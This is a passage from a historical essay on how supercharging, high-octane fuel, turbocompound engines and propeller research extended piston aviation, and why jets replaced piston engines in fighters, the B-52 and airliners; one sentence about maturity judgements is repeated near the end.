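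Gears from the crankshaft could drive the impeller. This arrangement was compact, but it used some of the engine's power, and a gear ratio that suited high altitude wasted power near the ground. An exhaust-driven supercharger used a small turbine in the exhaust. The turbine ran on energy that would mostly have been wasted, and more energy was available as the aircraft climbed and the outside pressure fell. But it needed bulky ducts and metal that could survive very hot gas. DuBois, in *Altitude Performance of High-Output Aircraft Engines*, considered the exhaust-driven type convenient for the engine manufacturer, because the builders of the turbine and the aeroplane had to deal with any trouble.

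A single impeller can raise air pressure only so far before it has to spin dangerously fast. For impellers with a rim speed of 1,300 feet per second, the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Two-Stage Supercharging* gives the maximum height for supplying air at 50 inches of mercury as 14,000 feet with one impeller and 32,000 feet with two in series. That pressure is about 1.7 times normal sea-level pressure. To reach it, the supercharger had to multiply the outside pressure by 2.8 at 14,000 feet and by 6.2 at 32,000 feet.

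Compression also heats the air. At 32,000 feet the outside air is about 225 K (−48 °C). If the compressor is 70 per cent efficient, a 6.2-fold rise in pressure brings the air to about 440 K, or 170 °C. Engineers therefore added a radiator between the two stages (an intercooler) or after them (an aftercooler), despite its weight and drag. Cooling the air from 440 to 350 K at the same pressure makes it 26 per cent denser, so the engine gets that much more air from the same compressor.

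Compression that warms a kilogram of air by 215 K takes about 216,000 joules of work, so an engine that used one kilogram per second would need about 290 horsepower to drive its supercharger. This supports Bramson's argument that a piston engine could not reach the 69,000 feet in Whittle's proposal. At that height, a supercharger would have to compress the air about 22-fold just to restore sea-level pressure.

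### The Merlin's second stage

The Rolls-Royce Merlin, the 12-cylinder engine of the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters, shows how much a second supercharger stage could achieve. The Merlin X had only one stage, an impeller with a choice of two gears. Its makers rated it at 1,010 horsepower at 17,750 feet, while test engineers measured 970 at 16,000 feet, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin*.

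The Merlin 61 of 1942 had two impellers in series and an aftercooler, and gave 1,390 horsepower at 23,500 feet. If the Merlin X's power fell in proportion to air density above its rated height, it would have given about 830 horsepower at that altitude, making the Merlin 61 about two thirds more powerful. Only part of this gain came from the second impeller, since the Merlin 61 also ran at a higher intake pressure, which needed better fuel.

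At 30,000 feet, the Merlin 61 produced about 300 horsepower more than the single-stage engine of the previous Spitfire, and the new Spitfire was nearly 70 miles per hour faster. Stanley Hooker led the supercharger work before he took over Rolls-Royce's jet engines. In a passage from the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Aircraft Engine Performance Analysis*, he later wrote that an extra thousand feet could decide whether the Spitfire or its opponent survived.

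American engineers had the same goal. *Altitude Performance of Allison V-1710-93 Engine and Two-Stage Supercharger* describes bench tests meant to get 1,200 horsepower out of an Allison engine at 29,000 feet. Jet fighters were already in service when Taylor and Dotsey (1950), in *Report on Calibration of Pratt and Whitney R-2800-32W Engine*, measured the altitude performance of another piston engine with a two-stage supercharger.

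### Fuel, detonation and water

Supercharging soon reached a limit set by the fuel. Normally, a flame spreads smoothly through the cylinder from the spark plugs. If the mixture is too hot and dense, the last part of it explodes before the flame arrives. This detonation, or knock, can destroy a piston within minutes. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock, and adding tetraethyl lead raises that number.

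On ordinary 87-octane petrol, the Merlin of 1939 could run at a boost of 6¼ pounds per square inch and produce 1,030 horsepower. Boost is the intake pressure above normal sea-level atmospheric pressure, which is 14.7 pounds per square inch. On 100-octane fuel, pilots could use a boost of 12 pounds and get about 1,310 horsepower. This raised the absolute intake pressure from 21 to 26.7 pounds per square inch, an increase of 27 per cent, and power rose by the same proportion.

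The basic engine could tolerate much more. For an attempt on the speed record in 1937 and 1938, Rolls-Royce strengthened the pistons and connecting rods of a Merlin and ran it on special fuel at a boost of 27 pounds. *Rolls Royce Merlin 76* reports that it gave 2,160 horsepower and completed a 15-hour run at 1,800. The Rolls-Royce R, the racing engine from which Price says the Merlin was derived, had already produced 2,783 horsepower in 1931 at a weight of 0.58 pounds per horsepower. Much of the later progress therefore consisted of getting racing performance from engines that could run for hundreds of hours on fuel available in large quantities.

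By 1945 the best fuel was grade 115/145. The two numbers are its ratings for weak and rich mixtures. The 145 means that an engine running on a rich mixture could produce about 45 per cent more power before detonation than on pure iso-octane, the 100-octane reference fuel. Price says that Merlins using this fuel reached 30 pounds of boost and more than 2,800 horsepower. The boost is plausible, but most late-war Merlins produced just under 1,800 horsepower, so the power figure probably comes from an experimental engine.

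Water injection gave pilots a similar gain for a few minutes at a time. A pump sprayed water, usually mixed with alcohol to stop it freezing, into the intake air. The water cooled the air as it evaporated. Three kilograms could cool 100 kilograms of air by about 70 K if all of it evaporated before reaching the cylinders. The engine could then run at a higher boost without detonation. In the Republic P-47 fighter, water injection raised emergency power from 2,000 to about 2,300 horsepower.

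Price finds that the largest gains came from steadily refining stable designs, and that manufacturers experimented with new engine layouts mostly in peacetime. During the war they concentrated on a few types they could mass-produce. The most powerful was the Pratt & Whitney R-4360, which had 28 cylinders in four rows and 56 spark plugs, and produced over 4,300 horsepower on 115/145 fuel. Price writes that by the end of the war the largest piston engines were complex, expensive and heavy compared with gas turbines.

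### The turbocompound engine

An exhaust-driven supercharger uses only part of the energy in the exhaust. A turbocompound engine sends more of that energy to the propeller through turbines geared to the crankshaft. The best-known example was a version of the 18-cylinder Wright R-3350, which powered the last large piston airliners, the Douglas DC-7 and later models of the Lockheed Super Constellation. It had three turbines, each driven by the exhaust of six cylinders, and they added about 450 horsepower at take-off. According to Price, the R-3350 produced 1,750 horsepower in 1939 and eventually over 3,700. Only the turbocompound version reached the higher figure.

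The British Napier Nomad went further. Its core was a 12-cylinder diesel, which avoids the usual detonation limit because the fuel enters only after the air is compressed. A turbine in the exhaust drove a large compressor and exchanged power with the crankshaft through a variable gear. The final version produced about 3,100 horsepower. The table compares the best fuel consumption of both engines with the figure Buckingham used in his 1922 calculation. The Nomad's figure includes a small contribution from exhaust thrust.

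| Engine | Pounds of fuel per horsepower-hour | Share of the fuel's heat turned into power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aircraft engine, 1922 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Wright R-3350 turbocompound, early 1950s | 0.38 | 36% |
| Napier Nomad II, 1954 | 0.345 | 40% |

The difference mattered a great deal on a long flight. Four engines that together deliver 8,000 horsepower for ten hours burn 36,000 pounds of fuel at 0.45 pounds per horsepower-hour and 30,400 pounds at 0.38. The 5,600 pounds saved is about the weight of 28 passengers with their luggage.

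The power recovery turbines, as Wright called them, also made the R-3350 harder to maintain, and mechanics nicknamed them "parts recovery turbines". The Nomad weighed about 1.15 pounds per horsepower, roughly twice as much as a turboprop of similar power. The British government cancelled it in 1955, before it entered service.

In both engines, the compressor and turbine did part of the work that pistons had done before. If designers had continued in this direction, the cylinders would have become little more than a combustion chamber, making the engine a gas turbine. The German engineer Neugebauer similarly observed in 1943 that an engine compresses air in several steps and expands it in several more, and that in theory a designer could leave out either the pistons or the turbine.

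### The speed record

On 26 April 1939, Fritz Wendel set a speed record of 469 miles per hour (755 kilometres per hour) in a Messerschmitt Me 209. The aircraft had been built for the attempt, and its engine could run at full power only briefly. Steve Hinton set the current piston-engine record of 531.5 miles per hour over a three-kilometre course in 2017. He flew Voodoo, a heavily modified P-51 Mustang fighter with a Merlin engine. The previous record of 528.3 miles per hour had stood since 1989.

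The record has risen by 13 per cent in 78 years. By the cube law, that takes about 45 per cent more power, if drag and propeller efficiency stay the same. Pilots set these records at low altitude, where the air is dense, and piston fighters could go faster higher up. In August 1944 an experimental version of the P-47, the XP-47J, reportedly reached 505 miles per hour at about 34,000 feet, or Mach 0.76. But a jet, the Gloster Meteor, took the overall record to 606 miles per hour in November 1945, six and a half years after Wendel's flight.

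### Schelp's lecture of 1943

Helmut Schelp, the German Air Ministry official who had urged engine firms to start work on jets, argued in a lecture to the German Academy of Aviation Research on 2 July 1943 that the main research effort should shift from piston engines to jets. *Papers From The German Academy Of Aviation Research* (Schelp, Kamm and Zobel, 1943) includes the lecture and the discussion that followed. Schelp said that the latest attempts to improve the piston engine showed it had reached its limits. He reviewed the engine's growth only in general terms, and based his argument on comparing engines at given flight speeds rather than on extending a growth curve.

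Engine builders judged their products by shaft power, and by weight and fuel consumption per horsepower. Schelp thought these measures had become misleading because they left out propeller efficiency and the drag of the housing around the engine, neither of which mattered much at low speed. He proposed measuring net thrust instead, which is the engine's thrust minus its own drag.

Schelp calculated that the Junkers Jumo 222, a large piston engine with an exhaust-driven supercharger, would have about zero net thrust at 235 metres per second (846 kilometres per hour), because all its thrust would go into pulling the engine itself through the air. At half that speed, thrust would be twice as large and drag a quarter as large, so seven eighths of the thrust would remain for the rest of the aircraft, if the propeller were equally efficient. He added that the true limit was lower, because he had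 assumed an ideally smooth housing.

He compared the Jumo 222 with the BMW 018, a large turbojet then in development:

| Flight speed | Measure | Jumo 222 (piston) | BMW 018 (turbojet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 km/h | Net thrust for the same frontal area | 1 | about 3.5 |
| 828 km/h | Engine weight per kilogram of net thrust | 8 kg | 1.8 kg |
| 828 km/h | Fuel per kilogram of net thrust | equal | equal |

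The difference in weight is so large partly because 828 kilometres per hour is close to the speed at which the piston engine produced no net thrust. The fuel figures contradicted the common belief that turbojets always burned much more fuel than piston engines. He calculated that at an altitude of 11 kilometres and a range of 5,000 kilometres, the piston engine's lower fuel consumption was no longer an advantage above 634 kilometres per hour. He still preferred piston engines for transport and ground-attack aircraft flying at 500 to 700 kilometres per hour at lower altitudes.

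Hans Multhopp, an aircraft designer, objected that such comparisons left out too much. A turbojet would burn about its own weight in fuel just climbing to the altitude where it was most economical. A piston engine's housing often held the landing gear, which a jet aircraft had to carry in its fuselage. But the piston engine's cooling system caused drag that was hard to calculate. He expected both types of engine to remain in use and warned against devoting all research to one of them.

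Schelp had promoted jets for years, and his figures for the BMW 018 were only projections because it never flew. The lecture came almost four years after the first jet flight and a year after the Messerschmitt 262 first flew on jet power, so it shows how an official justified a change already under way, not what started it. Still, it meets the requirements of a stated point of failure and a calculated alternative better than anything written in the 1920s. Schelp's limit was also about right. Voodoo's record is 855 kilometres per hour, although it flew near the ground, where the speed of sound is higher, and in an airframe stripped for racing.

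### Gas turbines with propellers

A turboprop keeps the propeller but replaces the piston engine with a gas turbine. The turbine extracts more of the hot gas's energy than a turbojet's does, and drives the propeller through a gearbox. At moderate speeds, a turboprop uses much less fuel than a turbojet. Kinney (2017), in *The Power for Flight*, writes that propellers are more efficient below about 500 miles per hour and jets are more efficient above that speed.

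The first turboprop airliner, the British Vickers Viscount, carried its first paying passengers in 1950 and entered regular service in 1953. It had four Rolls-Royce Darts and cruised at a little over 300 miles per hour, no faster than the best piston airliners. The Darts burned more fuel per horsepower than a turbocompound engine, but they were light, ran on kerosene and vibrated far less, which passengers noticed. Vickers built more than 440 Viscounts, so turbine engines clearly had advantages for airlines unrelated to flying near the speed of sound.

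The Soviet Tupolev Tu-95 bomber, which first flew in 1952, took the propeller much closer to its limit. Each of its four engines eventually produced nearly 15,000 horsepower, more than three times as much as the R-4360, and drove two four-bladed propellers turning in opposite directions. Published figures for its top speed go up to 575 miles per hour (925 kilometres per hour). The propellers are 5.6 metres across and turn at about 750 revolutions per minute, so rotation alone moves the tips at 220 metres per second. At top speed and 25,000 feet, the aircraft flies at Mach 0.83 and the propeller tips reach Mach 1.09.

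The speed of the Tu-114, an airliner based on the bomber, is better documented. In 1960 the airliner averaged 545 miles per hour over a 5,000-kilometre circuit with a 25-tonne load. That is faster than Voodoo flew over three kilometres, and shows that a lack of engine power had limited piston aircraft at least as much as the propeller had. American designers also planned turboprops for the B-52 at first, but changed to jets.

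The Tu-95 is still in service, mainly because of its long range, but most turboprops today fly short routes. On a 300-mile flight, a turboprop cruising at 315 miles per hour takes only about 20 minutes longer than an aircraft cruising at 480, even before allowing for the time both spend climbing and descending, and it burns less fuel. A propeller also gives high thrust at low speed, which is useful on short runways.

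### Swept blades and the propfan

Propeller research in the United States almost stopped in the mid-1950s because jets worked well and their fuel cost about 10 cents a gallon. NASA returned to the subject after oil prices rose in 1973 and 1974. Mitchell and Mikkelson (1982), in *Summary and Recent Results From the NASA Advanced High-Speed Propeller Research Program*, reported that conventional turboprops were about 80 per cent efficient up to Mach 0.5, after allowing for the drag of the engine housing, but that their efficiency fell quickly at higher speeds. At Mach 0.8, the speed of a jet airliner, they expected an advanced propeller to be about 75 per cent efficient and a turbofan about 65 per cent.

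The new type, which became known as the propfan, had eight or ten thin, curved blades. It had to absorb three to four times as much power for its size as an ordinary propeller, or it would have been too large and heavy. NASA and the propeller maker Hamilton Standard tested small models in a wind tunnel at Cleveland. At Mach 0.8, the tips of the eight-bladed models moved at Mach 1.14. In simple theory, sweeping a blade back by 45 degrees reduces the speed of the flow at right angles to it to 71 per cent of the full speed, or about Mach 0.81 at the tip. The engineers also shaped the hub and housing to slow the air near the roots of the blades.

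The eight-bladed model with 45 degrees of sweep was 78.7 per cent efficient at Mach 0.8, just below the 79.5 per cent that NASA had assumed in its fuel studies. Sweep accounted for only a small part of this efficiency, since a similar propeller with straight blades was about 3 percentage points less efficient at Mach 0.8 and 4 points less at Mach 0.85. NACA's thin straight propellers had reached 75 to 80 per cent at Mach 0.9 in the 1950s, though the tests are not strictly comparable. The newer models improved more in noise and in the power they could absorb than in efficiency. Sweep made them about 6 decibels quieter close to the blades during cruise.

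A ten-bladed model propeller was slightly more efficient than the eight-bladed one up to Mach 0.75, but less efficient above that speed. The engineers painted its blades white over red and released solvent into the air, which stripped the white paint where the flow was strongest. The pattern showed shock waves spreading from the crowded roots to about halfway along the blades.

Mitchell and Mikkelson expected a propfan airliner to use 15 to 30 per cent less fuel than a turbofan airliner at Mach 0.8, and 25 to almost 40 per cent less at Mach 0.7. *The NASA high-speed turboprop program* gives maximum reductions of 30 per cent in fuel but only 15 per cent in direct operating costs, relative to the aircraft then in service. General Electric and other firms flew full-size propfans in the late 1980s. By then oil was cheap again, and airlines did not want to pay for a new, noisy engine.

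### The open fan in 2025 and 2026

The current successor to the propfan is the open fan of CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French manufacturer Safran. A turbofan's fan sits inside a casing, and a larger casing adds more weight and drag. Removing the casing allows a larger fan, which moves more air at a lower speed and so has a higher propulsive efficiency. CFM's design has one rotating row of blades and a fixed row behind it that straightens the swirling air. Airbus, which has tested scale models with CFM in wind tunnels, describes the aim as combining a turboprop's fuel economy with a turbofan's performance (Airbus, 2025).

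CFM started the programme, called RISE, in 2021. CFM International's *Open Fan advances toward flight test demonstration* (2026) reports that the programme had run about 500 test campaigns by July 2026 and had completed preliminary design reviews for the fan blades and fixed vanes. Safran was preparing to test a full-size front section of the engine in France. CFM aims to cut fuel consumption by more than 20 per cent compared with engines now in service. It describes RISE as a technology demonstration and "not a product for sale".

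No complete open fan had run by then. Aviation Week's *CFM's Open Fan Passes Preliminary Design Review Milestone* (2026) reported that CFM was only beginning to make parts for the first ground demonstrator. Flight tests on a converted Airbus A380 will not start before 2029, according to AirInsight. ICAO's *Taking Flight Towards Greater Sustainability with CFM International's RISE Initiative* (2025) gives the second half of the 2030s as a possible date for an engine based on this work.

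The fuel target is also uncertain, since Boeing has questioned how much of the saving will remain once the engine is on an aircraft. An open fan is so large that it needs a differently shaped wing to clear the ground, and no other company is developing one for this size of airliner, so airlines would probably have only one engine supplier if Airbus chose it. AIN's *Assessing Airbus' Engine Options for Next-Gen Narrowbody Airliner* (2026) reports that Lars Wagner, the head of Airbus's commercial aircraft business, said in October 2026 that the company would "probably not" offer both an open fan and a conventional engine.

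### How the improvements affected the jet

Better fuel and two-stage superchargers did most to delay the need for a jet. They kept piston fighters competitive throughout the war and made a new engine seem less urgent to anyone who judged by next year's aircraft. In the 1950s the turbocompound engine delayed the need for jets on long-range airliners, because early turbojets burned too much fuel to cross an ocean economically. Pan American did not begin jet services between New York and Paris until October 1958. Improving piston engines also took up engineers' attention. Kinney writes that in 1940 the engine division at NACA's Langley laboratory was working on things like cooling fins for piston engines, and had no place for unconventional engines.

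The supercharger also helped to create the jet. It influenced the design of Whittle's compressor, and Hooker, Anselm Franz and General Electric applied their experience with superchargers to turbojets. Every gain in supercharger efficiency weakened the usual objection to the gas turbine. High-octane fuel did not help in a comparable way, since a jet engine has no detonation limit and can burn kerosene. The turbocompound engine came too late to contribute much.

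Piston engines still power most light aircraft. Price attributes this to their low cost and simple maintenance. Gas turbines are also harder to make efficient at small sizes, because the gap between the blade tips and the casing cannot shrink in proportion to the engine, so a larger share of the air leaks past the blades.

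## Why jets replaced piston engines, and whether the prediction was the cause

In the twenty years after the Heinkel 178 flew in 1939, jets replaced piston engines first in fighters, then in long-range bombers, and last in airliners. Each group of buyers compared the engines for a particular job, and propeller losses near the speed of sound were only one consideration.

### Jet fighters in the Second World War

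The Messerschmitt Me 262 and the Gloster Meteor both reached front-line units in the summer of 1944. The Me 262 flew at about 540 miles per hour at 20,000 feet, roughly 100 miles per hour faster than the American P-51D Mustang (437) or the Spitfire XIV (448). The first Meteors reached only about 415 miles per hour, so Britain's first jet fighter was slower than its best piston fighter. Later Meteors with Derwent engines came close to 500 miles per hour in 1945.

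Propeller losses, including those from compressibility at the blade tips, explain only a small part of the Me 262's advantage. At its speed, the piston engine's weight for its power was a bigger problem. One pound of thrust at 375 miles per hour is equivalent to one horsepower. If each of the Me 262's two engines still gave 1,200 pounds of thrust at 20,000 feet, together they delivered about 3,460 horsepower at 540 miles per hour. To match that with an 80 per cent efficient propeller, a piston engine would have needed some 4,300 horsepower. At about 1 pound per horsepower, the best ratio of the time, it would have weighed 4,300 pounds, compared with roughly 3,200 for the two jets. Even a propeller with no losses would have needed 3,460 horsepower, which no fighter engine then in service could deliver.

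The German engines wore out much sooner than the British ones. The Welland could run for 150 hours between overhauls and the Jumo 004 for only 25, according to figures from Giffard's book that Russell quotes in his review. Budrass puts wartime production at some 745 turbojets in Britain and almost 6,500 in Germany. About a third of the German engines never entered service. At 25 hours each, the rest could have run for about 108,000 hours before their first overhaul, compared with about 112,000 for the British engines if they all lasted as long as the Welland. By this rough measure, Germany's much larger output gave it no more flying time.

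Neither jet had much effect on the war, and the Allies won control of the air with piston fighters. German factories built about 1,400 Me 262s, but the most sorties the jets flew in one day was about 55, on 10 April 1945, against more than a thousand American bombers. Allied pilots learned to attack Me 262s during takeoff and landing, because a turbojet gives much less thrust at low speed than a propeller and the planes accelerated slowly.

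According to Goyer, in *Aviation Breakthroughs*, the fastest piston fighters were obsolete within a few years of the end of the Second World War. In September 1948 an American F-86 jet fighter set a speed record of 671 miles per hour, 140 miles per hour faster than any piston aircraft has since flown over a record course. Propellers lose efficiency at such speeds even with very thin blades, so the predicted limit did apply here. But where speed mattered less, air forces kept piston aircraft longer. The American Skyraider, a piston-engined attack aircraft that could carry a heavy load and stay in the air for many hours, was still flying combat missions in Vietnam in the 1960s.

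### Whether Germany built jets because they were cheap

Britain and the United States could wait for better jet engines, while Germany put an engine with a 25-hour life into mass production. Giffard argues that Germany did so largely because jets were a simpler and cheaper substitute for piston engines. In her account, the German Air Ministry had failed to develop faster piston-engined fighters and was short of metals and skilled workers. A Jumo 004 took about 700 hours of labour to build and a piston engine took 3,000, although BMW had cut that to 1,250 for some piston engines by the end of the war. Concentration camp prisoners built many of the jet engines at the underground Nordwerk factory in the Harz mountains.

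Budrass disputes that shortages determined the design in this way. Junkers began work on a version of the Jumo 004 that used smaller amounts of scarce metals soon after the original first ran in October 1940, when Germany's position was far from desperate. German engineers remembered the inferior substitutes of the First World War and insisted that new materials perform as well as the old ones. The new version was also 100 kilograms lighter. The engineers failed to find a turbine alloy as heat-resistant as the nickel-rich British one, so the blades lasted only 25 hours, but the Luftwaffe could manage this by replacing engines on a strict schedule.

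A short engine life also mattered less in an aircraft that was unlikely to last long. In 1942 a Messerschmitt 109 on the Eastern Front flew for 65 hours on average before it was lost or damaged beyond repair, and a Focke-Wulf 190 in the west for only 25. An Me 262 that lasted 25 hours would have used one pair of engines, which took 1,400 hours of labour to build. If it lasted 65 hours, it would have needed three pairs, which took 4,200 hours if all of them were new. Overhauling used engines would have reduced that figure, but jets clearly saved labour only if the aircraft were lost quickly or the alternative was a piston engine that took many hours to build.

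Budrass argues that the Luftwaffe sacrificed aviation petrol to get the jet. On 25 May 1943 Erhard Milch, who was in charge of aircraft procurement, approved mass production of the Jumo 004. At the same meeting he decided to switch two synthetic fuel plants from aviation petrol to diesel fuel, which was safer in the new engines. Retooling Junkers's factories would also reduce output while workers learned to make the new engine. Budrass thinks officials would have accepted these losses only for an aircraft with much better performance. He also doubts that anyone could make such a complicated machine under death-camp conditions, because workers needed a minimum of food and safety to become efficient.

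Giffard replies that she never said the ministry adopted jets to save petrol. She says it could switch the plants to diesel only because it had already decided on jets. She called the engine an "Ersatz" because it was worse than existing piston engines in some important respects, and she believes the Luftwaffe would have kept using powerful piston engines if they had been less costly to make and improve. On labour, she notes that the study Budrass cites covers Volkswagen and Henschel, neither of which made jet engines. She concedes that she used bomber engines in her cost comparison because, by the end of the war, German industry was not making high-powered piston engines for fighters. Her figure of 3,000 hours may therefore overstate the labour a fighter engine would have required.

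Separating the start of development from mass production resolves part of the disagreement. In February 1939, before the war and its shortages, the ministry planned to spend heavily on turbojets, so the hope of higher speed explains the start better than low cost does. Shortages and labour policy explain more of what happened in 1944. Junkers built 234 of the engines in the second quarter of that year and 894 in the third, and Budrass himself attributes the increase partly to workers freed when the ministry cancelled bomber contracts. Giffard's claim that Germany designed the engine for production by camp prisoners is harder to reconcile with design work that began in 1940, though later changes may have had that purpose.

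### The choice of engines for the B-52

A long-range bomber was a harder test for the turbojet because it had to carry fuel for thousands of miles. *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* (Mandeles, 1998) traces the American decision through the Air Force's letters and memoranda. In November 1945 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could carry 10,000 pounds of bombs to a target 5,000 miles away and return, at 300 miles per hour. It wanted to reach the Soviet Union from North America with an atomic bomb. At that speed a propeller worked well, but a turbojet of the time would have used far too much fuel.

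Boeing's first proposal, in the spring of 1946, weighed 400,000 pounds and had straight wings and six Wright T-35 turboprops. For the next two years, officers in Washington disagreed with those at Air Materiel Command, the Air Force's engineering and procurement organisation in Ohio, about the aircraft's size, speed and range. The required speed rose to 420 miles per hour in June 1947 and to at least 500 by March 1948, mainly so that the aircraft would spend less time over defended territory. Meanwhile, the required range fell from about 12,000 miles to 8,000, which was acceptable because the aircraft could refuel in the air.

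The higher speed made the propeller's limit relevant. At 35,000 feet, 500 miles per hour is about Mach 0.75, slightly above the speed at which Delano and Carmel's thick-bladed propeller began to lose efficiency at every blade angle. In November 1947 Colonel Clarence Irvine of Strategic Air Command wrote that the board responsible for the requirements had information showing poor propeller performance above 450 miles per hour. But more recent studies by propeller companies put efficiency above 80 per cent at speeds up to 540 miles per hour. He also reported that a jet bomber weighing less than 300,000 pounds would have a range of only about 6,000 miles. These figures did not settle the choice, because the propeller might still work at the required speed and the jet could not reach the required range without refuelling.

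The turboprop had more immediate problems. Its turbine turned much faster than a propeller could, so it needed a reduction gear, which Air Force engineers expected to take a year and about a million dollars to develop. They allowed at least 22 months for the propeller, and in 1946 nobody had fixed its diameter. In 1947 the T-35 and a backup engine took about 60 per cent of the Air Force's engine development budget. Wright proposed making the engine housings 26 inches longer, which would reduce the aircraft's range by 355 miles. Most of these difficulties would have arisen even if propellers had worked perfectly near the speed of sound.

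Colonel Pete Warden, who was in charge of bomber projects at Air Materiel Command, argued in December 1947 that turbojets were more feasible at about 500 miles per hour unless propellers improved. He encouraged Pratt & Whitney to continue work on a turbojet without telling the Air Staff in Washington, and later asked Boeing to study a jet version of the bomber. Boeing compared two versions with the same basic airframe, each weighing 280,000 pounds after refuelling:

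| | Turboprop version | Turbojet version |
|---|---|---|
| Range with 15,000 pounds of bombs | 8,000 miles | 6,750 miles |
| Top speed near the target, at 35,000 feet | 500 mph | 536 mph |
| Cruising speed for longest range | 464 mph | 483 mph |
| Ceiling near the target | 42,000 feet | 45,200 feet |

The jet version had 16 per cent less range and a 7 per cent higher top speed. Over 4,000 miles of enemy territory, it would save about 32 minutes out of eight hours. Boeing's engineers considered this a reasonable trade, but the figures alone were hardly an overwhelming case for the jet.

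In October 1948 General Howard Craig, the senior officer in Washington responsible for equipment, wrote that future large bombers would use turbojets unless supersonic propellers became practical. He thought neither development was close enough to justify skipping the turboprop. Less than two weeks later, on Thursday 21 October, Warden told a visiting Boeing team in Dayton, Ohio, to give up the turboprop and propose a pure jet. The engineers worked in their hotel over the weekend and on Monday gave him a 33-page proposal and a balsa-wood model. The design had wings swept back by 35 degrees and eight Pratt & Whitney J57 turbojets. Warden approved it on his own authority and hoped his superiors would agree.

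Craig had accepted that the propeller had a limit but still preferred it for the next bomber, so belief in the limit was not enough to settle the choice. By October, better evidence about the airframe had also made the jet more attractive. Flights of the XB-47, a smaller jet bomber with swept wings, had shown only about 75 per cent of the predicted drag. With a quarter less drag, an aircraft can fly a third further on the same fuel, a gain larger than the jet version's loss of range. Swept wings would have helped a turboprop too, as the Soviet Tu-95 later showed. Boeing was also developing a better method of refuelling in flight.

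The choice still depended on a forecast, because the J57's much lower fuel consumption was not demonstrated until 1949. Mandeles writes that in the late 1940s nobody had unambiguous evidence favouring either kind of engine. He credits the outcome to the arguments between Washington, Air Materiel Command and the companies, which kept the Air Force from settling too early on a straight-winged turboprop. That is plausible for the B-52, but one successful programme is not enough evidence that such disputes usually lead to better aircraft. The expected loss of propeller efficiency strengthened Warden's case, but the T-35's delays, the XB-47's low drag and in-flight refuelling better explain why he could make the change in 1948.

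### Jet airliners and the cost of speed

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers from London to Johannesburg in May 1952. It carried 36 people at more than 450 miles per hour, about 150 miles per hour faster than many piston airliners. Its four turbojets burned so much fuel that it had to make five stops on that route and could not carry a useful load across the Atlantic. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air because of metal fatigue in their pressurised cabins, and the airline stopped flying the type. The accidents delayed British jet services by about four years, although they had nothing to do with the relative merits of jets and propellers.

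Boeing spent about $16 million of its own money on the prototype of its 707, which flew in July 1954. The company had already built large swept-wing jet bombers, and the first 707s used a civil version of the J57, the engine Mandeles credits with making jet transport economically feasible. So the Air Force had already paid for much of the development when airlines began to order the aircraft. It also ordered a large fleet of related tankers to refuel its bombers.

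The jet's high fuel consumption was less of a disadvantage than it seemed because a faster aircraft carries its passengers farther in an hour. Suppose, roughly, that a Douglas DC-7C carries 90 passengers at 340 miles per hour and an early 707 carries 140 at 550. The DC-7C then provides about 31,000 seat-miles an hour (a seat-mile is one seat carried one mile), and the 707 provides 77,000, about 2.5 times as many. If they burn 2,900 and 13,000 pounds of fuel an hour, the 707 uses about 1.8 times as much fuel per seat-mile. But kerosene was considerably cheaper than high-octane petrol, which offset much of the difference. The jet also spread the hourly cost of its crew over far more seat-miles, and its engines soon ran much longer between overhauls than large piston engines did.

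Airlines could also buy turboprops, which were slower than turbojets but burned less fuel. The Bristol Britannia, a turboprop, began flying passengers across the Atlantic in December 1957, at a little over 350 miles per hour. Less than a year later, BOAC's new Comet 4 and Pan American's 707 were crossing it much faster. The 707 cruised at about Mach 0.8, where the propellers then available lost efficiency, so airlines that wanted to fly at 550 miles per hour had to use jets. The predicted limit explains why propellers could not provide that speed, but it doesn't explain why airlines were willing to pay for it.

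### Demand, runways and competition

Geels (2006), in *Co-evolutionary and multi-level dynamics in transitions*, treats the move from propeller to jet aircraft between 1930 and 1970 as a change in the whole aviation system, including markets, passengers' habits, regulation and infrastructure as well as engines. He distinguishes three levels: niches, where people can develop a new technology with some protection from ordinary competition; the established system (the "regime"); and the wider conditions around it (the "landscape"). A transition occurs when developments at all three levels reinforce one another. Military aviation served as a niche for the jet because air forces would pay for speed when airlines could not.

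Demand for air travel was growing before jets could have caused it. Airlines introduced cheaper tourist fares across the North Atlantic in 1952, and by 1958 more people crossed that ocean by air than by sea. This growth gave airlines enough passengers to fill larger aircraft. In the United States a government board regulated fares, and on international routes airlines set them jointly through their trade association, so airlines competed heavily on speed and comfort. When Pan American ordered 45 Boeing and Douglas jets in October 1955, other airlines had good reason to order jets as well, regardless of what they expected to spend on fuel.

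Jets also required changes to airports. The first long-range jets needed runways of up to about 10,000 feet because they had low thrust at low speed and landed fast. Airports had to lengthen runways and deal with complaints about noise, and public authorities paid for much of this work. Little of this was predictable from aerodynamics in the 1920s, but it strongly affected when airlines could use jets.

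Geels's account explains the timing better than a theory about engines alone. But if every important change contributes to a transition, it is hard to tell which ones were necessary. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (2015), an article on environmental changes in aviation, asks researchers who use this approach to study failed and incomplete transitions too. It also notes that an innovation can seem mature to one group and immature to another. Warden and Craig disagreed in this way about the turbojet in October 1948.

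The paper also notes that an innovation can seem mature to one group and immature to another, as the turbojet did to Warden and Craig in October 1948.

### The turbofan replaces the turbojet

The pure turbojet dominated long-range air travel for only a few years. A turbofan spreads the same energy over more air, so its exhaust is slower and quieter. At a flight speed of 250 metres per second, lowering the average exhaust speed from 600 to 450 metres per second raises propulsive efficiency from 59 to 71 per cent. This gives about a fifth more thrust for the same fuel, not counting losses in the fan and the turbine that drives it.

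Whittle held a patent on an arrangement related to the turbofan by 1937, but airlines did not get turbofans until about 1960. Rolls-Royce's Conway came first, though it powered only 69 of the 1,519 Boeing 707s and closely related 720s. General Electric then developed an engine with a fan at the back. In January 1958 the head of Boeing's 707 programme warned Pratt & Whitney that Boeing would switch to General Electric's engine unless Pratt & Whitney offered a turbofan too. Pratt & Whitney replaced the front stages of its J57 compressor with a fan. The resulting engine entered airline service in 1961 and also powered the last version of the B-52.

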